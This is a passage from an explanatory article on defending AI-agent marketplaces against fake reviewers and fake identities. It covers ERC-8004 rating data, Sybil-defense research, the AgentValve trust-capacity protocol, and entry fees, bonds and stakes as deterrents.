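On Ethereum, the pattern looks like self-promotion. Flagged reviewers had rated 81 per cent of the rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service, which are the ones a buyer might choose. Where these agents also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised their scores by a median of 15.9 points. On BSC and Base, flagged ratings were lower than the others or about the same, so inflating scores can't be the whole explanation. An operator might also generate ratings to make a platform look busy, collect rewards for activity or test software. On Base, many of the tags concern risk, and some of these ratings may come from automated monitoring services. A service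 that posts through many accounts may not intend fraud, but a buyer would still be wrong to count each account as a separate opinion.

### Could the method flag honest reviewers?

If 300 real customers of the five weather providers each withdrew five dollars' worth of currency from the same exchange, the method would flag them all as one coordinated group. Exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from a few shared wallets, and these are often ordinary accounts rather than smart contracts. Xiong and colleagues describe no filter for exchange wallets, no minimum group size and no estimate of how often the method is wrong.

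A platform that opens accounts for its users could cause the same error if it also sent each new user a few cents for fees, because it would then be the first funder of all of them. Ethereum's earlier draft suggested that applications could cover the fees so that their users could rate for free. In the study's registration data, one account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. The researchers treat this as a platform distributing identities, not as one party running thousands of agents.

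The appendices give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings cite a payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 713 of them. In 669 of the 770 cases, the citation matches a real payment on the blockchain, nearly always through one escrow service. Even if these include all 57 ratings from unflagged reviewers, the other 612 come from flagged ones. Some of these flagged reviewers may have paid themselves, as D's operator would through its fake customers, or cited someone else's payment. But others may be real customers whose platform funded their accounts.

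The method can also miss coordinated reviewers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. Fifty-six made exactly eight transactions before their ten ratings. This pattern is some of the most convincing evidence of automation in the study, but the shared-funder rule excludes these accounts because their first funder was a contract. The researchers found them by tracing who had called the contract.

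The percentages in the table show how many reviewers share a funder, so they could overstate or understate how many are fake. The broader finding, that most of the ratings do not come from independent customers, has better support because it doesn't depend only on funding. On BSC, one group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. These were about three quarters of all ratings on the chain, and 73 per cent of them gave a score of 70. On Base, 41 per cent of the agents with ratings had no registration file, so buyers had no listed way to reach them. An exchange's shared wallet would not explain either pattern.

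The evidence is weakest for Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote fewer than half the ratings and no single group dominates in the same way. The data also end in May, and the registries have grown a lot since then, so the current shares may differ.

### The designers' defence

ERC-8004's designers never offered the raw average as a measure of trust. Ethereum's draft warns that fake customers can inflate an agent's reputation even when the agent must authorise its reviewers. It says the standard contributes by making feedback public in a common format, and that other companies are expected to build reputation systems on top of it. The function that calculates an average requires the caller to name the reviewers to include, according to Docs.rs' *erc8004* documentation.

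This division of work is reasonable in theory. Cheng and Friedman's theorem means that a better universal average would not have solved the problem, whereas a list of chosen reviewers gives the buyer its own viewpoint. For example, the freight company could count only ratings from ten port authorities it knows.

Xiong and colleagues reply that the tools this defence relies on don't yet work. Buyers can filter by reviewer or by tag, but the expected systems for judging reviewers have not appeared, and the tags have no fixed units. Outside services can calculate better scores, but they start from the same ratings. One such service, Helixa, already ignores the raw average and publishes its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only buyers who use it.

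A programmer can also easily meet the requirement to name reviewers without choosing any. Another function returns everyone who has rated an agent, and passing that whole list to the averaging function gives the raw average again. The researchers say that most applications do not filter reviewers, although they did not measure this.

Both sides are largely right because they are answering different questions. The designers set out to publish feedback and have done so. But a buyer who wants to know today whether C is reliable still needs a list of trustworthy reviewers, which the standard cannot supply.

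### Six recommendations

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back. In the October version, their recommendations are still addressed to a future revision of the standard:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders.
2. Give every tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, and create one tag for overall ratings on a fixed scale. One project has already made its own version of the registry that limits ratings to the range from 0 to 100.
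3. Replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, limit how much each reviewer counts, and give more weight to scores that rest on many distinct reviewers with evidence.
4. Require each rating to refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. If that is too strict at first, the registry should at least report how many ratings have such evidence.
5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for instance with a deposit that a dishonest reviewer can lose.
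6. Provide a standard filter against fake reviewers, including limits on how much accounts with the same funder can count together.

The first two would make the registry easier to use, whether or not anyone attacks it. The others vary in how much they would hinder D's operator.

A median stops one extreme rating from deciding the result, but many ratings together still can. If all 20 of D's honest ratings are 70, adding 21 ratings of 100 raises the median to 100. Those 21 ratings would cost the operator about six cents on Base, less than the 11 cents for the 40 ratings it would need to move a capped average. Only the limits on each reviewer, and some way to tell reviewers apart, would make the attack harder.

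Giving more weight to agents with many ratings helps only if the ratings are hard to produce. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight to the score of an agent with 1,024. On Base, 1,024 ratings cost less than three dollars, so this rule would need a separate filter for fake reviewers. The third recommendation is better because it counts distinct reviewers with evidence.

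Requiring a verified payment would eliminate the ratings that cost only a fee. The registry itself would have to confirm the payment, since reviewers can write anything in the linked file. However, D's operator could still pay itself and recover nearly all the money, and customers of free services could no longer leave ratings.

Limits on accounts with the same funder raise the exchange problem again. If the limit applies to exchange wallets, thousands of honest customers who withdrew money from one exchange share a single reviewer's influence. If it exempts them, D's operator can fund each fake account with a separate withdrawal from that exchange. The accounts in this study had no such rule to avoid, but attackers can plan around a rule once it is public. The method is therefore likely to work better for studying past ratings than as a permanent defence.

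## Trust networks that cap the loss fake identities can cause

A limit on accounts with the same first funder is an attempt to find and remove fake reviewers. Its mistakes are serious because an honest reviewer who looks fake loses all influence, while an undetected fake keeps as much as anyone. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, call this approach Sybil detection. They contrast it with Sybil tolerance, which is MeritRank's aim. Under Sybil tolerance, provider D's operator could keep its 200 fake customers but gain only a limited amount from them.

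Both approaches use a graph of relationships between parties and assume that an attacker can create any number of identities but only a limited number of relationships with honest parties.

### Random walks that look for fakes

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed a way for members of a network to detect fake identities without a central authority. It uses a graph that links people who know each other in real life. A link between an honest person and one of the attacker's identities is called an attack edge. An attacker with 20 honest friends has 20 attack edges, however many fake identities it runs.

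For each link a route can arrive by, a member chooses in advance, at random, the link it will leave by. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. Each identity sends out one long route and registers its public key with the members along it. A member accepts a stranger if their routes meet and the member at the meeting point has the stranger's key on record.

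Two long routes among honest members almost always meet. A fake's route can meet an honest one only by crossing an attack edge, and all routes that cross the same attack edge merge, after which they differ only in how many steps they have left. If a route has 2,000 steps, fewer than 2,000 distinct routes can come out of one attack edge, and each route has room for one key. In a simulated network of a million honest people, SybilGuard admitted nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge, so an attacker with 500 honest friends could add about as many fakes as there are honest people.

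*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced this to about ten fakes per attack edge, so the attacker would need nearly 100,000 honest friends. It replaces the long route with many short ones. In a simplified version, two members each pick links at random from the whole network and accept each other if they have picked one in common. If the network has a million links and each member picks 1,000, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 3,000 picks each, it is over 99.9 per cent. To pick a link, a member takes a short random walk and keeps the last link it crosses.

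This works only if few walks enter the attacker's region. With g attack edges and n honest members, a walk of l steps from a random honest member crosses an attack edge with probability at most gl/n. For 1,000 attack edges, a million members and 20 steps, that limit is 2 per cent. The honest region must also be "fast mixing", meaning that a short walk is about equally likely to end on any link in the region, wherever it began. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in tests on the social sites Friendster and LiveJournal and on a network of computer scientists who had written papers together.

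### Why real social networks fit badly

Later studies disputed both assumptions. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes. The four use different algorithms, but all rank identities by how well they are connected to a trusted starting member. One test used a network of two 256-member groups with few links between them. The schemes agreed closely on the top 256 identities, which were the starting member's own group. Such schemes can't tell an honest member of another group from a fake, and an attacker can exploit this by creating a few links to the starting member's group.

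In *SoK*, a 2013 survey that included its own experiments, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues found that the schemes achieve fast mixing partly by discarding people. Before it runs, SybilLimit repeatedly removes members with fewer than five links until everyone left has at least five. This removed over 85 per cent of the members of a network of Wikipedia editors. On a Facebook network from New Orleans, the researchers simulated an attacker that copied the whole honest network and proposed as many links to honest people as they had among themselves. SybilLimit worked well when people accepted 1 per cent of the proposals, but deteriorated quickly as acceptance rose towards 10 per cent.

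Real attackers may not need such an elaborate copy. *Social Turing Tests* (2013) reports that realistic fakes were befriending legitimate users and defeating most automated detection. On the Chinese network Renren, fakes were isolated from one another and had many honest friends, rather than forming a cluster behind a few attack edges. When Alvisi and colleagues simulated this pattern on the Facebook network, SybilLimit ranked a random honest member above a random fake only 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

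They recommend that each member try to identify trustworthy people only within its own community, and that networks add simple checks. Researchers at Renren could find over 98 per cent of the fakes by flagging accounts that had fewer than half their friend requests accepted and whose friends rarely knew each other. A fake can pass the acceptance check by befriending other fakes. If honest people accept one request in ten, the fake needs seven fake friends for every honest one. Having that many fake friends would push the attacker back towards the isolated cluster that SybilLimit can detect.

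### Is there a comparable graph for AI agents?

Agents don't have friendships, so the links between them would have to come from business, and past payments are the easiest to observe. To test AgentValve, their payment protocol for agent markets, Zhang and colleagues collected 491,079 Ethereum transactions made by owners of registered agents from 29 January to 2 August 2026. Of these, 12,527 were payments from one owner to another, involving 1,055 owners. These payments form a graph with 1,628 links and 137 disconnected pieces, the largest of which contains 213 owners. SybilLimit relies on random walks, which cannot leave the piece they start in, so it would reject nearly everyone.

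A denser graph would not solve the problem of attack edges. People hesitate before befriending a stranger, but a shop sells to anyone who pays, and a buying agent is supposed to try new suppliers. If a single nine-cent purchase counted as a relationship, D's operator could form thousands of relationships in a week.

Supply contracts between operators are harder to obtain because they take staff time and either side can sue. Links such as shared membership in a port association have a similar advantage. But contracts are often confidential, and a hobbyist with one good agent may have none. These links could probably support a list of trusted partners among established companies, but not an open market where new agents arrive every hour.

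A payment graph is more useful if nobody treats a link as proof of honesty. A satisfactory nine-cent purchase can justify trusting the seller with nine cents, and a system that limits each link to the amount of the purchase doesn't need to determine whether the seller is fake.

### Credit that runs out

Three earlier systems apply this idea to spam, votes and fraud. Ostra (2008) gives each link in a social network some credit. A message can go through only if every link on some path from sender to receiver has credit, and it uses up one credit on each of those links. If a spammer's identities have five credits in total on their links to honest people, they can send those people only five more messages than they receive from them, however many identities the spammer creates.

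SumUp (2009) protects online votes from fake identities. It chooses a vote collector and places credit on the links around it. Each vote uses up credit along a path to the collector, so an attacker with a thousand identities but only three links to the rest of the network soon runs out of credit. Bazaar (2011) is closest to the freight company's problem, because it deals with marketplaces such as eBay. It allows a purchase only if the paths from buyer to seller can together carry the full price. Bazaar reserves that capacity during the sale and removes it permanently if the buyer reports fraud.

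Mistakes do less damage in these systems than in Sybil detection. Viswanath and colleagues point out that a poorly connected honest user may have some transactions refused but is unlikely to lose them all. However, each kind of application needs its own rules. SumUp still assumes a fast-mixing honest region, as Viswanath and colleagues noted in 2010. Ostra's credit can run out between two honest groups if one sends far more messages than it receives. Searching for paths also takes time. Bazaar could need over six seconds on a network with 3.3 million links.

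### A payment under AgentValve

AgentValve (October 2026) adapts Bazaar to agents that pay one another without a marketplace operator. Each link in its trust network has a capacity measured in money, such as dollars in a stablecoin. The designers initially choose some honest agents as "TrustRoots" and give capacity to some of their outgoing links. A smart contract keeps the official record.

Suppose the freight company trusts a port agency with $10, the port agency trusts provider C with $8, and the company wants $5 worth of wind readings from C.

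1. The buying agent asks a pathfinder, a program that searches the public trust network, for paths to C with at least $5 of free capacity in total. Anyone can run a pathfinder, and a bad one can do little harm because the contract checks its answer.
2. The contract checks that the links exist, that no path is longer than the permitted maximum and that every link has enough capacity. It then pays C and reserves $5 on both links in a single operation. If any check fails, no money moves.
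3. The buying agent rates the purchase. Good feedback releases the reservation and creates $5 of direct trust from the company to C. Bad feedback destroys the reserved capacity on every link of the path. Neutral feedback only releases it, and so does silence until the deadline.

| Capacity | Company to port agency | Port agency to C | Company to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | $10 | $8 | none |
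| After payment | $5 free, $5 reserved | $3 free, $5 reserved | none |
| After good feedback | $10 | $8 | $5 |
| After neutral feedback or none | $10 | $8 | none |
| After bad feedback | $5 | $3 | none |

AgentValve protects later buyers by reducing the amount that anyone can send to C through the same chain of trust. It is not an escrow or an insurance scheme, because C receives the money at once and bad feedback does not return it. If C cheats, the port agency loses no money, only some of the capacity that other buyers could have used.

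### Twenty units for any number of fakes

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the limit with an attacker that has four fake identities and sets the capacities between them at 1,000. Only two links lead from honest agents into this group, and each has a capacity of 10. If honest buyers have paid 7 to one fake and 9 to another and have not yet rated either purchase, the contract has reserved 16 of the 20 units. Honest buyers can then send only 4 more to the whole group, including any fakes the attacker has just created.

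In general, at any moment,

money that honest buyers could lose ≤ free capacity + reserved capacity

where both capacities are totals over the links in the cut between honest agents and the attacker. The proof follows the same argument about cuts as the one for maximum flow. Reservation adds something that maximum flow lacked. When a buyer calculated each score separately, D and a million fakes could each score 3. Here, a payment to one fake uses capacity that the others would need.

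The limit covers only the money that buyers pay for services, not the harm that a false reading could do to a ship.

### Attackers who pose as buyers

Bad feedback destroys capacity, so an attacker could use it to harm honest agents. The attacker could buy from one of its own identities along a path through honest agents, get its money back and report fraud. The honest agents would lose trust links they need for their own trade.

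Such a path can enter the honest region only through a link on which one of the attacker's identities trusts an honest agent. In many networks, anyone can claim to trust someone, but in AgentValve this link gains capacity only when the attacker pays the honest agent and rates the purchase as good. When the attacker later reports fraud, it also loses its own entry capacity.

Each path may have at most H_max links, and at least one of them is the entry link, so an attacker can destroy at most H_max − 1 units of capacity between honest agents for each unit of entry capacity it uses. If D is the total capacity the attacker destroys and P is the total it has paid honest agents, then D ≤ (H_max − 1) × P. With a maximum of six links, an attacker that has paid honest sellers $10 can destroy at most $50 of capacity.

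On the Ethereum graph, attackers destroyed less than this limit because low-capacity links further along the path restricted their payments. When paths could have up to eight links, attackers destroyed an average of 3.6 units per unit paid. On an artificial path with equal capacities, they destroyed exactly H_max − 1 units per unit paid, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limit cannot be tightened. But their closing discussion derives a tighter limit, the larger of 1 and H_max − 2. The artificial test appears to count every link that starts at an honest agent, including one that leads back to the attacker, whereas the definition counts only links between two honest agents.

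P also overstates the attack's cost. An attacker that buys $10 of readings gets the readings, and an honest seller may refund the purchase without removing the capacity it created, so the attacker's net cost could be far below $10.

Damage also depends on which links the attacker destroys. In the Ethereum graph, removing the most central link disconnected 11.8 per cent of the pairs of owners that had been connected by a path, compared with 0.3 per cent for an average link. Removing the five most central links disconnected 29.8 per cent. Larger artificial networks with more links per agent were much less fragile.

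### The evaluation

Zhang and colleagues tested the loss limit on artificial networks and on five regions of the Ethereum graph that they treated as the attacker's, adding as many as 10,000 fake identities. Under AgentValve, the amount at risk stayed at the capacity of the cut. It grew in proportion to the number of fakes under two comparison rules, which let buyers spend more as a provider's positive reports or reported sales increased. These results confirm that the software follows the theorem, but they are weak evidence about a real market because the researchers chose the regions and did not have attackers try to win new trust.

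The cost results are more informative. A payment over one direct link used 168,741 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. At the prices the researchers assumed, that costs $0.04 to $0.21. They call this case common because a well-rated first purchase creates a direct link, and 87 per cent of the payments in their data went to an owner that the paying owner had paid before. A single path of eight links would cost about $0.11 to $0.56, and eight separate paths of that length about $0.67 to $3.36. Good feedback adds $0.01 to $0.08.

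Agent payments average about nine cents, so even in the cheapest case, using the protocol could cost between half and more than twice the purchase price. These costs are based on Ethereum's fees, and fees on other blockchains can be far lower. For now, the protocol makes more sense for a $50 data subscription than for a single wind reading.

Many payments would also fail for lack of trust. The researchers sampled 100 pairs of owners with some path between them and tried to send about $12 or less from one to the other. With up to four paths of at most six links each, 41 per cent of the payments went through. With up to eight paths of at most ten links, 50 per cent did. In 44 per cent of cases, the payment would have failed however many paths and links were allowed. Only 1.8 per cent of all pairs in the graph have any path from one to the other, so fewer than one in a hundred random pairs could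 trade this way.

In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, all sampled payments succeeded using up to eight paths of eight links. The researchers expect real markets to become denser, but their data don't show whether this will happen. Raising H_max to allow longer paths helps honest strangers trade, but it also increases the damage a malicious buyer can do.

### When buyers report too late

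The limit of 20 covers only the amount at risk at any one moment, so total losses can exceed it over time. It also relies on buyers to discover bad service before the deadline. Suppose the deadline is a week, but buyers need a month to discover that wind readings were invented. The contract treats their silence as neutral and restores the capacity, so the attacker can take another 20 the following week. After ten weeks, it has taken 200. If a buyer's software rates every correctly formatted file as good, the limit will even rise.

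A longer deadline gives buyers more time to check a result but keeps capacity out of use for longer. A malicious buyer can repeatedly reserve capacity through honest agents and stay silent until each deadline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest different deadlines for different services, but leave the design to later work. A deadline of minutes might suit a currency conversion, since the buyer can check the result immediately. The deadline for a weather forecast should fall after the period it covers, when the buyer can compare the forecast with the actual weather.

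### Attackers who earn trust before they cheat

An attacker can also raise the limit by behaving well. Suppose the freight company trusts D directly with $10 and buys $10 of good readings. The company's good feedback releases the $10 and adds another $10, so D can now receive $20. If the company then buys as much as the limit allows each time, its next four purchases are $20, $40, $80 and $160. By then D has sold $310 of good readings, and its limit is $320, all of which it can take for invented readings.

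D also keeps the $310 from its honest sales, so its only cost of building trust is producing the good readings. In general, a buyer's direct trust in a seller equals the starting amount plus all the buyer's well-rated purchases from that seller, minus what bad feedback has destroyed. The protocol doesn't reduce this trust with age, so a seller could receive one very large order because of years of small sales.

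AgentValve still prevents D from using fake customers to create this trust, which cost less than a cent in the public registry. But the limit protects a buyer better from strangers than from a patient supplier, so the freight company would still need its own cap on each order.

### Honest roots and poor newcomers

Zhang and colleagues' proofs assume that every TrustRoot is honest, following earlier systems such as EigenTrust, which relies on pre-trusted agents. They do not explain how a market should choose the roots.

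A corrupt root would be especially dangerous to new buyers. A new buying agent trusts nobody yet, so AgentValve lets it make its first purchase through a root without any capacity on its link to that root. AgentValve checks only the link from the root to the seller. If D's operator controls both the root and the seller, that link lies inside the attacker's region, where the operator can raise capacities by trading with itself. The cut would then no longer limit what new buyers could lose.

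Buyers don't trust new providers enough to buy from them, so a new provider can pay a root a non-refundable fee and receive an equal amount of capacity, if the root's budget allows. An honest weather company that pays $100 can have up to $100 of unrated orders through that root at a time, and can earn more capacity from satisfied buyers. An attacker that pays $100 and immediately cheats buyers of $100 gains nothing, and splitting the fee among a thousand identities gives each one ten cents of capacity. But if the victims miss the deadline, the contract restores the $100 of capacity, and the attacker can cheat again without paying another fee.

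## Making new identities costly

Under AgentValve, a new provider can pay a fee to enter. An entry fee can also deter whitewashing, because an operator that abandons an identity with a bad reputation has to pay again for a new one. Long before AI agents began to trade, economists had worked out how high such a fee must be and what it costs honest newcomers.

### Why newcomers pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community whose members can change their names for free. In each period, everyone plays one round with a random partner. The payoffs are those of Loiseau's game (1 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both cheat, and 2 for the cheater and −1 for the victim if only one cheats). A share α of the players then leaves for good, and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but nobody can tell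 a newcomer from an old player with a new name. Players occasionally make mistakes, for example when a lost connection looks like cheating.

If names were permanent, a mild rule would sustain almost full cooperation. Players would cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. The rule fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, earn a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return in the next round as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

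The community could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence. That would deter deliberate cheating, but one mistake would end all cooperation. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds doesn't help in a large community. If 10,000 players each make one mistake every 1,000 rounds, about ten mistakes occur each round, so the punishment never stops.

Friedman and Resnick found a more durable rule, which they call "paying your dues". Established players cooperate with one another but cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this. A player who breaks the rule gets no further cooperation under the old name and is treated as a newcomer again under a new one.

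Suppose a tenth of the players leave each period, the community is large and mistakes are very rare. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, established players must then cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. A newcomer averages about −0.05 in the first period, which is 1.11 less than an established player's average of about 1.06. A player who cheats has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the game long enough to suffer this loss, so the expected loss is 1, which equals the gain from cheating.

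These dues are partly wasted, since a cheated newcomer gives up 2 and the established player gains only 1. Players recover some of their dues when they become established, but the average payoff still falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). That is about 0.95 in this example, and 0.89 if a fifth of the players leave each period. The loss would be larger in agent markets with high turnover.

Friedman and Resnick also proved that no equilibrium improves much on dues, provided that the population is large, mistakes are rare and fewer than 30 per cent of players leave each period. In any equilibrium, established players must on average do better than newcomers, by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating and returning under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for established players to cheat newcomers. Compared with cooperation, this lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1 and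 the newcomer's by 2, whereas if both cheated, the pair would lose 2 and the newcomer only 1.

In the weather market, a new provider could pay its dues by selling readings to established buyers at a discount. Friedman and Resnick consider this kind of transfer more efficient than having newcomers start with low-stakes trades. But small first orders limit how much a buyer can lose to a dishonest newcomer.

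The model assumes that the public record is always correct, and that each player uses one name at a time and can't choose a partner. These assumptions don't hold in agent markets. In the weather catalogue, provider D's operator could create a new identity and have it pay its dues to another identity the operator controls, at almost no cost. Dues deter cheating only if they go to parties that the newcomer's operator doesn't control.

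### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick give two ways to spare newcomers this treatment. The simpler is an entry fee for each name. If the market shares the fees equally among its participants, someone who stays for an average time gets the money back. However, people then have a reason to stay after they stop trading, and those who leave early lose money. Sharing the fees also helps an attacker with many identities, because an operator that holds 60 per cent of the names gets back about 60 per cent of every fee it pays.

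If the market keeps the fees or gives them to charity, some honest people can't afford to join. In Friedman and Resnick's example, poor players value a unit of money a hundred times as highly as rich ones, and a typical stay in the game is worth 10. A rich player loses 0.01 for each unit of the fee and has a 90 per cent chance of still being in the game to pay it, so the fee must be about 111 to outweigh a gain of 1. Poor players would lose 111 to gain 10, so they would stay away. Friedman and Resnick add that the best compromise will often exclude some players and still fail to deter the richest.

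The other option is to give people free names that they cannot replace. An intermediary verifies each person's identity and issues them one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier per market. People may still use ordinary names, but others will not trust those names, so honest players choose permanent ones. This removes the need for dues from newcomers, and the mild rule for permanent names works again.

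The intermediary does not need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick use a cryptographic method called a blind signature, which they compare to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes the chosen name on a letter, seals it in the envelope, and signs the outside. The intermediary confirms that it has not served this applicant before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The applicant should wait a random time before using the name, or the intermediary could guess whose it is from the timing.

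This option puts no burden on newcomers, but it has the usual weaknesses of relying on an issuer, and each shell company could probably get its own permanent name. Mistakes also become more serious. If a thief or a false accusation ruins an honest operator's name, the operator cannot start again unless the market allows replacements, and dishonest operators will ask for replacements too.

### How much a new identity must cost

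Suppose an operator gains g by cheating today and must then pay F for a new identity in the next period. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar in the next period. It is less than 1 because people prefer to have money sooner, and because the operator may leave the market before the payment is due. Cheating does not pay if

δF ≥ g

F ≥ g/δ

If cheating gains $10 and δ is 0.95, a new identity must cost at least 10/0.95, or $10.53.

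Dues have the same effect in instalments. If a newcomer pays d in each of n periods, cheating does not pay if

d(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ g

At $3 a period, three periods of dues are worth 3 × (0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.8574), or $8.13 today, which is less than the $10 gain. A fourth period adds $2.44, and the total of $10.57 exceeds the gain.

Both calculations assume that a cheat always loses its name. If buyers notice only half of all frauds, the price of a new identity has to double to $21.05. The calculations also assume that the operator wants to come back. An operator that plans to leave after one last fraud will never buy another identity, so the price makes no difference to it. To deter that operator, the market must already hold something valuable that the operator owns.

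### Fees, puzzles and bonds

Proof of work replaces the entry fee with a puzzle that takes computing power to solve. Each newcomer can solve it on arrival, because the puzzle only has to be expensive. Douceur's tests use puzzles to tell parties apart, so everyone must solve them at the same time. With proof of work, nobody has to collect money, but the electricity is wasted, whereas a fee can pay for something useful. The puzzle also costs less for anyone with cheaper computing. If D's operator can compute at a tenth of a hobbyist's cost, a puzzle that costs the hobbyist $10.53 costs the operator $1.05.

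With a bond, an honest operator gets its money back and loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere. A $100 bond locked for a month at 5 per cent a year costs 100 × 0.05 / 12, or about $0.42. This is good for honest operators, but it also means that locking up money hardly deters an attacker. The deterrent is slashing, the loss of the bond after someone proves a fault. If p is the probability of proof and B is the bond, and the delay before slashing is short, cheating does not pay if

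pB ≥ g

If victims can prove one fault in ten, it takes a $100 bond to deter a $10 gain.

| | Entry fee | Proof of work | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to an honest operator | The whole fee | Computing time and electricity | Interest, plus the risk of wrongful slashing |
| What a cheat loses | The price of its next identity | The cost of the next puzzle | The bond |
| Deters an operator about to leave | No | No | Yes, while the bond is locked |
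| Who must detect cheating | Buyers, who then avoid the name | Buyers, who then avoid the name | An arbiter or program that can take the bond |

The bond must stay locked until buyers have had time to discover a fraud. If buyers need a month to discover that wind readings were invented, and D's operator can withdraw its bond after a week, the bond won't deter that fraud.

The bond must also cover all the orders that are open at once. Suppose D has a $100 bond and fills 20 orders of $10 each with invented readings. If each buyer has an independent one-in-ten chance of proving the fraud, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. D's operator gains $200 and expects to lose $88.

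### Who proves the fault

Some faults are easy to prove. If C signs two different wind speeds for the same station and hour, anyone with C's public key can show that at least one is false, and a program could slash the bond automatically. An invented but plausible reading is much harder to expose. The buyer needs either a reliable record from the station or an arbiter who can decide whether to believe the buyer or C.

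Honest operators need smaller bonds when buyers can prove more frauds. If buyers could prove half of all frauds instead of a tenth, a $20 bond would deter a fraud that gains $10. ERC-8004's validation registry could hold such proofs if it goes live.

An arbiter can also be careless or corrupt, and a buyer might invent a complaint to hurt a competitor. If arbiters wrongly slash a $100 bond once in every 1,000 orders, an honest provider loses an average of ten cents an order, more than the nine cents that agents typically pay each other. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to bonds because fees don't require a central authority to judge conduct.

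### Stakes for AI agents

Xia and colleagues describe Sybil-resistant identity for AI agents as an open problem and name staked collateral as one possible basis for it. Collateral can limit how many identities a party has, but it doesn't show that two identities belong to different parties, because an operator with fifty times the minimum stake can back fifty agents.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for agent economies, sets the stake at about 3.8 times the gain from cheating. This figure assumes that the system detects cheating 80.5 per cent of the time and then takes a third of the stake, since 1 / (0.805 × 0.33) is about 3.8. More pessimistic assumptions about detection raise the multiple to 4.81, and more optimistic ones lower it to 3.35. If victims could prove only one fault in ten, the same penalty would require a stake of about 30 times the gain.

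*AgentCity* also requires each identity to lock 10 per cent of a job's value when it registers, so an attacker with ten identities must lock the full value. Unless someone proves the fraud, the attacker gets the money back and loses only the interest on the deposit. For a $1,000 job that lasts a month, that is $4.17 at 5 per cent a year.

A fixed stake also becomes too small as an agent attracts more business. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose reputation brings it orders. Each period, it can either serve its customers honestly for a fee or steal part of the money they entrusted to it and restart from a worse position. A better reputation increases both the future income the agent would lose by stealing and the amount it can steal now.

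Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger when reputation changes very slowly. Let s be the share of entrusted money that the agent can steal and f the share it earns as its fee. Without a stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

s > f/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the value today of earning the fee every period forever. The simulations use s = 0.7 and f = 0.06. If δ is 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20 for each dollar of orders per period, more than the 70 cents the agent could steal, so a better reputation gives the agent more reason to be honest. If δ is 0.90, the fees are worth only 60 cents, and the agent becomes more tempted to steal as its reputation improves.

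A stake proportional to an agent's orders reduces what the agent can gain by cheating, but it also makes honest work less profitable because it locks up money. Gatta and colleagues find that the first effect is larger if locking up a dollar for one period costs less than 1 − δ. With monthly periods and a δ of 0.95, the stake helps because capital at 5 per cent a year costs 0.42 per cent a month, well below the threshold of 5 per cent. If capital costs more than 1 − δ, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with many orders. Even then, as long as the stake costs less than the fee, it never makes cheating worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise stay honest. They leave the case of higher costs to later work.

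They also find that cheating is generally more attractive when part of an agent's old reputation survives it. Under a plain average, for example, a provider with 1,000 ratings of 100 still scores about 99 after ten victims each rate it zero. Cancelling its record after a proven fraud would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also make a wrongful verdict more damaging. In the model, cheating is always penalized and the numbers are illustrative, so it offers little guidance on how large stakes should be in today's markets.

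### Splitting a stake to protect it

An operator can also use extra identities to protect part of its deposit. Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025), in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, studied blockchain networks in which operators pledge the same deposit to several services. In their opening example, an attack requires 100 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and the attacker has 200. The attacker would risk all 200 under a single identity, but with two it can use 100 in the attack and keep the other 100 safe.

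A rule could slash only as much stake as the attack needed, so attackers would have no reason to hold any back. But under the version that Chitra and colleagues analyse, an attacker can reduce its loss by attacking with several identities at once. In one example, an attacker loses 1.33 units with one identity but only 0.99 with three identities that have the same total stake. Slashing the same fraction from every attacking identity prevents this, but attackers then benefit again from holding back part of their stake in some attacks on several services.

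Chitra and colleagues prove that no slashing rule can prevent both tactics in every case if it meets three conditions:

- Splitting a stake among identities that behave alike does not change the total penalty.
- After slashing, the attackers have no more stake left in the attack than the minimum it required.
- Nobody loses more than they staked.

The theorem covers attacks that require a minimum stake, and selling false wind readings does not require one. But the 200 ETH example also applies to agent markets. D's operator could commit fraud through D1, which has a small bond, and keep most of its money in D2's bond. A market can reduce this problem by limiting the total value of each identity's open orders to an amount that its own bond can deter it from stealing, so that D1 could take only small orders.

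### An entry price that rises during an attack

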